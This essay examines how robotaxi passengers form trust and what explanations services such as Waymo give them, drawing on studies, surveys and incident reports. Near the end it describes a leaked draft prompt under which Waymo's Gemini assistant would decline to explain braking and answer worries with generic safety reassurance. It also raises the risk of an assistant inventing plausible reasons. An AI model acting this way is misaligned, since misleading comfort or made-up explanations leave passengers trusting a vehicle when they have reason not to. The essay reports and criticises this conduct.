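For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people on 50-minute outings in Australia. A driver who did not speak to them stood in for the automation while the passengers discussed what they would want from a driverless vehicle.

Several people felt that riding in such a vehicle would require no new kind of trust. "We hand over trust to somebody else every day," one said, and another said that a driver they can't see might as well not be there. This high starting trust comes from having to rely on other people, so it does not depend on how well any particular vehicle drives. Ma and colleagues expect it to be fragile. A passenger can blame a bad taxi ride on that driver, but may lose trust in all driverless cars after an unexplained manoeuvre in one.

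After a hard stop, one participant wanted to be able to ask the vehicle "what just happened?" Another remembered how much it had helped when a companion explained that someone had pulled out in front of them. Most preferred speech to vibrations. They also found the clicking of the indicators reassuring, a simple signal of what the vehicle intends, although it wasn't designed for passengers.

They did not want constant commentary. One person imagined hearing about a bicycle behind the car and said "it's almost like it's mocking me", because they could do nothing with the information. Others enjoyed hearing about the surroundings and suggested a "tourist mode" that passengers could switch on. Opinions were also divided on this in the 2026 experiment with audio for visually impaired people. People agreed much more about getting out, when a passenger needs to know whether the car has stopped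 by the driveway or the path to the front door, and whether a pole is in the way.

Blind passengers are also more exposed to false explanations. Unlike the people in Kaufman's online experiment, they can't check an announcement against the road.

### People who have ridden and people who haven't

Everyone in the Berlin and Chinese interviews had been willing to get in an automated vehicle, which most people haven't done yet. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. Among those who had ridden in a driverless car, 40 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't.

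People who are already comfortable with automated vehicles are more likely to ride in one, and this self-selection could explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Among 1,000 adults who match the survey, 50 have taken a ride and 950 have not. About 20 of the riders and 48 of the non-riders are very comfortable. If riding has never changed anyone's mind, these 68 people were already very comfortable, and 20 of them (29 percent) took a ride, compared with 30 of the other 932 (3 percent). People who like the idea could plausibly be nine times as likely to try it.

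MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride-hailing service, even though Waymo operates in the county. Those riders are probably an unusual group.

JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023), an older survey from an American market-research firm, gives some idea of how unusual riders are, describing them as "new-tech adopters". According to ITS Digest, 51 percent of the riders surveyed kept their already high trust during a ride, 47 percent gained trust and 2 percent lost it. About half therefore had little trust to gain. The answers from the rest suggest that rides do raise trust, as they did in Guangzhou, although these riders were judging their own change in trust afterwards.

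A study could estimate the effect of riding on trust more reliably by offering free rides to a random half of a large group, including people who would never book one themselves, and later comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. This would show whether riding raises trust, but not whether it brings people's trust closer to what the vehicle can actually do.

Self-selection also distorts the list of what passengers want to know. Deng and He's interviewees were all under 30, and they typically took their first ride out of curiosity, on a friend's recommendation or because it was cheap. One paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 in a taxi. People too frightened to ride may have quite different questions, which can't be learned from interviews with riders. In the 2023 survey, 81 percent of non-riders wanted to hear about other people's experiences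 before trying a robotaxi.

### What people can't report

The Berlin rider who turned against unsupervised shuttles shows how far an imagined ride can differ from a real one. Before the trip, the rider could only imagine the braking. Much of the evidence about explanations still comes from people who only watched a video or looked at a picture of a screen. They can judge whether a sentence is clear, but they have to guess whether they would notice it, believe it or find it annoying on a real journey.

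People may also ask for things that don't help them understand the car, such as a particular kind of voice. Ten of the 17 drivers in the 2025 interviews discussed the voice, and many associated a human-like one with greater trust. A few thought a British or Australian accent would make the ride more pleasant. Preferences about what the car says can also mislead. Koo's drivers felt best when the message gave only the reason, but they drove best with the longer message.

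People also don't ask about things they believe they already know. One of Deng and He's riders was sure, wrongly, that the cabin camera was only for calls and recorded nothing. He thought companies should ideally store no data from inside the car, so the recording would presumably have mattered to him, but he had no reason to ask about it.

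## What robotaxi services tell their passengers

A passenger who wonders why a robotaxi has stopped can look at its screen or call a person. In Waymo's newest cars, they can also ask an AI assistant. Waymo describes these features in help pages, blog posts and a safety plan for a Californian regulator, but these descriptions don't show whether the features affect passengers' trust or make it better founded.

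### Before the car sets off

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which the company sent to the California Public Utilities Commission on 28 January, includes the safety plan. Waymo was then giving more than 450,000 driverless rides a week in four states. When people create an account in California, Waymo notifies them that their rides will be driverless, and they have to agree to this. Waymo then emails them information about taking a first ride. At the start of that ride, a safety video plays automatically on the car's screen, and they can replay it at any time.

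This works for someone who books their own first ride, but a friend who comes along may miss most of it. The notice goes only to the account holder, and if the account holder has ridden before, the video presumably doesn't play unless someone asks for it. On their first ride, the friend might get only a chime and a greeting with the account holder's name.

Waymo also prepares riders for hard stops. Its undated help page, *Fully autonomous FAQs*, describes the driving as cautious and defensive and warns of "more sudden braking than you're used to". If Kraus and co-workers are right, passengers should lose less trust after a hard stop they expected. But someone who has read the page will probably attribute the braking on the empty street to caution, even if the car mistook a plastic bag for something solid. A notice that the car sometimes brakes for harmless objects would prepare passengers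 just as well without leading them to rule out a mistake.

The same page answers "Yes" to the question of whether the cars are safe, and cites millions of miles of experience. Mileage shows how much practice the software has had, but not how often the cars crash. The safety plan is more informative because it refers to comparisons with human crash rates, but few passengers will read a letter to a regulator. An older help page, Waymo's *Hailing your trip*, says that an automated vehicle can't prevent every collision and that some could cause injury or death. This is honest but too general to help passengers judge a particular manoeuvre.

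### What the Californian rules cover

Waymo's letter follows the commission's Decision 20-11-046, which governs driverless passenger services in California. Under the passage Waymo quotes, a company should send the commission an updated passenger safety plan if it changes its operations in a way that materially affects the plan. Waymo calls its notices to new customers "essential" but does not name a rule that requires them.

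The quoted passage is about keeping the plan up to date and doesn't require anyone to explain why a vehicle brakes, waits or changes its route. It may still protect passengers indirectly. For example, Waymo would probably have to submit a new plan if it wanted to drop the video from first rides.

### Reasons on the screen

Waymo's screens have shown passengers reasons for the car's actions since at least October 2017. Fortune (2017) described a minivan display that showed "yielding to pedestrians" when the car stopped for someone about to cross, and lit up the crossing they were using. It displayed pedestrians and cyclists prominently, while trees and buildings appeared only about every five seconds.

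Waymo (2019) explained why it uses these messages in an August blog post. When a stop lasts longer than usual, passengers look at the screen first, so the company combined a simplified picture of what the sensors detect with a short message about the situation. For passengers who are texting or resting their eyes, the car uses sound, for example when it is about to arrive.

An undated article by Google Design adds that the planned path appears in green. The screen shows other vehicles as simple shapes but draws pedestrians and cyclists from the car's laser measurements, because riders think people are the most important thing for the car to notice. The designers wanted to show passengers that the car is aware of its surroundings, which sounds like an attempt to persuade. Because the picture uses real measurements, it can also reveal a failure if a passenger looks up in time to see a cyclist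 who is missing from the screen. In the Guangzhou trial, a similar display had no significant effect on trust.

Passengers can also choose how much they hear. Waymo's *Accessibility features*, another undated help page, lists full narration, standard announcements and a reduced setting. According to the January 2026 safety plan, the extra audio can include why the car is yielding. Any rider can use these settings, but they are in the accessibility menu, where a nervous first-time rider with good eyesight may not think to look.

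The car also announces some of its intentions. After a passenger presses "Pull over", a message confirms that the car is looking for a safe spot. Clarkson's Cybercab gave much the same message as it drove on. Waymo's plan lists the factors its cars consider, including parking laws, free space at the kerb, other road users and congestion. A message that named the deciding factor, such as "No stopping on this street", would tell passengers why the car had rejected a spot.

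### Asking a person

Waymo typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds, and its agents receive live information about the trip. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 800 metres in a minute, so a passenger who calls about a hard stop may be describing a street the car has already left. Motional, another robotaxi company, also offers a button that connects passengers to a person, and says they can use it to ask, for example, why the vehicle reacted a certain way.

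The support agent may not know the reason for the car's behaviour either. Fortune (2025) reported in January that on Mike Johns's second Waymo ride, the car repeatedly circled a car park. Johns asked whether someone had hacked it. The agent, who could do little to stop the car, suggested that it might have a "routing issue".

Human support seems better suited to a car that has stopped and can't continue. Waymo explains on an undated help page that a car sometimes "needs a moment to decide how to proceed". If it can't move off by itself, an agent calls the passenger and may send someone to drive the car. The screen then shows that person's name, picture and position on a map.

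### Rides that went wrong

Passengers have often had reason to want an explanation. Hively (2026) reported in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that some Waymo, Zoox and Tesla riders had experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. During Tesla's launch week in June 2025, passengers filmed cars braking suddenly and entering the wrong lane, according to Fox Business' *Tesla's newly launched robotaxi service experiences driving issues, traffic problems*. Engadget's *Tesla's first robotaxi rides are already running into a few bumps* describes a car whose steering wheel jerked back and forth before the car briefly crossed to the wrong side of the road.

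A Waymo ride in May 2026 shows how hard it can be to give passengers a useful reason for what the car is doing. ABC11's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a trip on Highway 101 when the car drove through the cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting for the Waymo to stop. Slade and his fiancé didn't know what was happening and feared for their lives.

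The message "Construction zone ahead" would not have helped the passengers much, because they could already see the cones. They needed to know that the car had made a mistake. But a car that could recognize this mistake would presumably have avoided it or stopped, so the car's explanations are least reliable when it is driving worst. A person watching through the cameras might recognize the mistake and tell the passengers, if they looked in time.

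Slade concluded that the technology was not ready, and had taken only one Waymo since. This judgement was sound for motorway roadworks. Records showed seven such cases in the Bay Area on a single day, and Waymo recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars and restricted their use on motorways. Avoiding Waymo on city streets as well may be undertrust, given its low crash rate in the IIHS comparison.

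### Gemini in Waymo

On 29 July 2026, Waymo announced a beta version of its AI assistant, for its new Ojai vehicles only. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* describes how passengers press an icon and speak to Gemini, Google's AI model. They can ask it to change the temperature, recommend a coffee shop, or give information about the journey and Waymo. Apart from passing on requests to pull over, it has no control over the car's movement or route, and it "does not have access to real-time driving data". In August, Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) repeated that Gemini is entirely independent of the driving system.

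Such an assistant can explain in general that the car uses sensors to detect pedestrians, but it can't truthfully explain why the car has just braked on an empty street, because it has no record of what the sensors detected. It can say that it doesn't know, refer the passenger to the screen, or guess. "Probably a pedestrian" would often be right, but a passenger who couldn't see anyone couldn't tell when it was wrong.

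In December 2025, Wong published an earlier draft of the assistant's instructions in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. The file, more than 1,200 lines from the code of Waymo's app, forbade the assistant to explain, confirm, deny or comment on the car's real-time actions, or to use a defensive or apologetic tone. A Waymo spokesperson responded that some of these features "may or may not come to our rider experience".

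| | Draft found in December 2025 | Product announced in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Unreleased | Beta version, in Ojai vehicles |
| Information about the drive | Could look up the car's location, but had no tool for reading what the sensors detected | No real-time driving data |
| A request to stop the car | Refer the passenger to the "Pull over" button | Pass the request on |
| A question about why the car braked | Decline to explain, then give a general statement about safety | Not covered in the announcement |

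Electrek (2026) described the released assistant as a product version of the leaked one. The released assistant probably did develop from the leaked one, but at least one capability changed between them, so the ban on explanations may have changed too. The lack of driving data is more certain, because Waymo says the released assistant doesn't have it. This limits what Gemini can truthfully explain, whatever its current instructions are.

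### Whether the assistant should know more

Keeping driving data from the assistant has some clear advantages. With only a partial record of events, a fluent assistant could easily give a convincing but false reason for what the car did, and in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, false reasons lowered people's confidence in the driving. Liability may also matter, because after a collision a passenger or a court might treat the assistant's guess as the company's own account. Concern about liability would explain why the draft banned comments on accidents, though Waymo's announcement doesn't give this as a reason.

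Safety is a weaker argument for withholding data. Passengers should not be able to talk an assistant into driving faster, and Wong found that the draft ruled this out. But that risk justifies denying the assistant control of the car, not withholding data from it. The assistant could receive information from the driving system through a one-way connection.

The main problem with the separation is that the assistant can comfort passengers without informing them. Under the draft, the assistant would answer a nervous remark such as "That seems close" with sympathy and an assurance that the car keeps a safe distance from everything it sees. The passenger would hear this whether the car had left plenty of room or had nearly hit someone. If the worry was justified, the reply would encourage the passenger to trust the car more when they had reason to trust it less. A passenger who criticized the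 driving would instead get a general statement about safety and a suggestion to send feedback through the app.

A small change would avoid most of this. The assistant could read out, word for word, the current message the car already produces, such as "yielding to pedestrians". When there was no message, it could say that it didn't know and offer to call a human agent, using a tool the draft assistant already had. Passengers would then get the same reason from the assistant as from the screen. That reason could still be wrong, and on a ride like Slade's there might be no correct one to read out.
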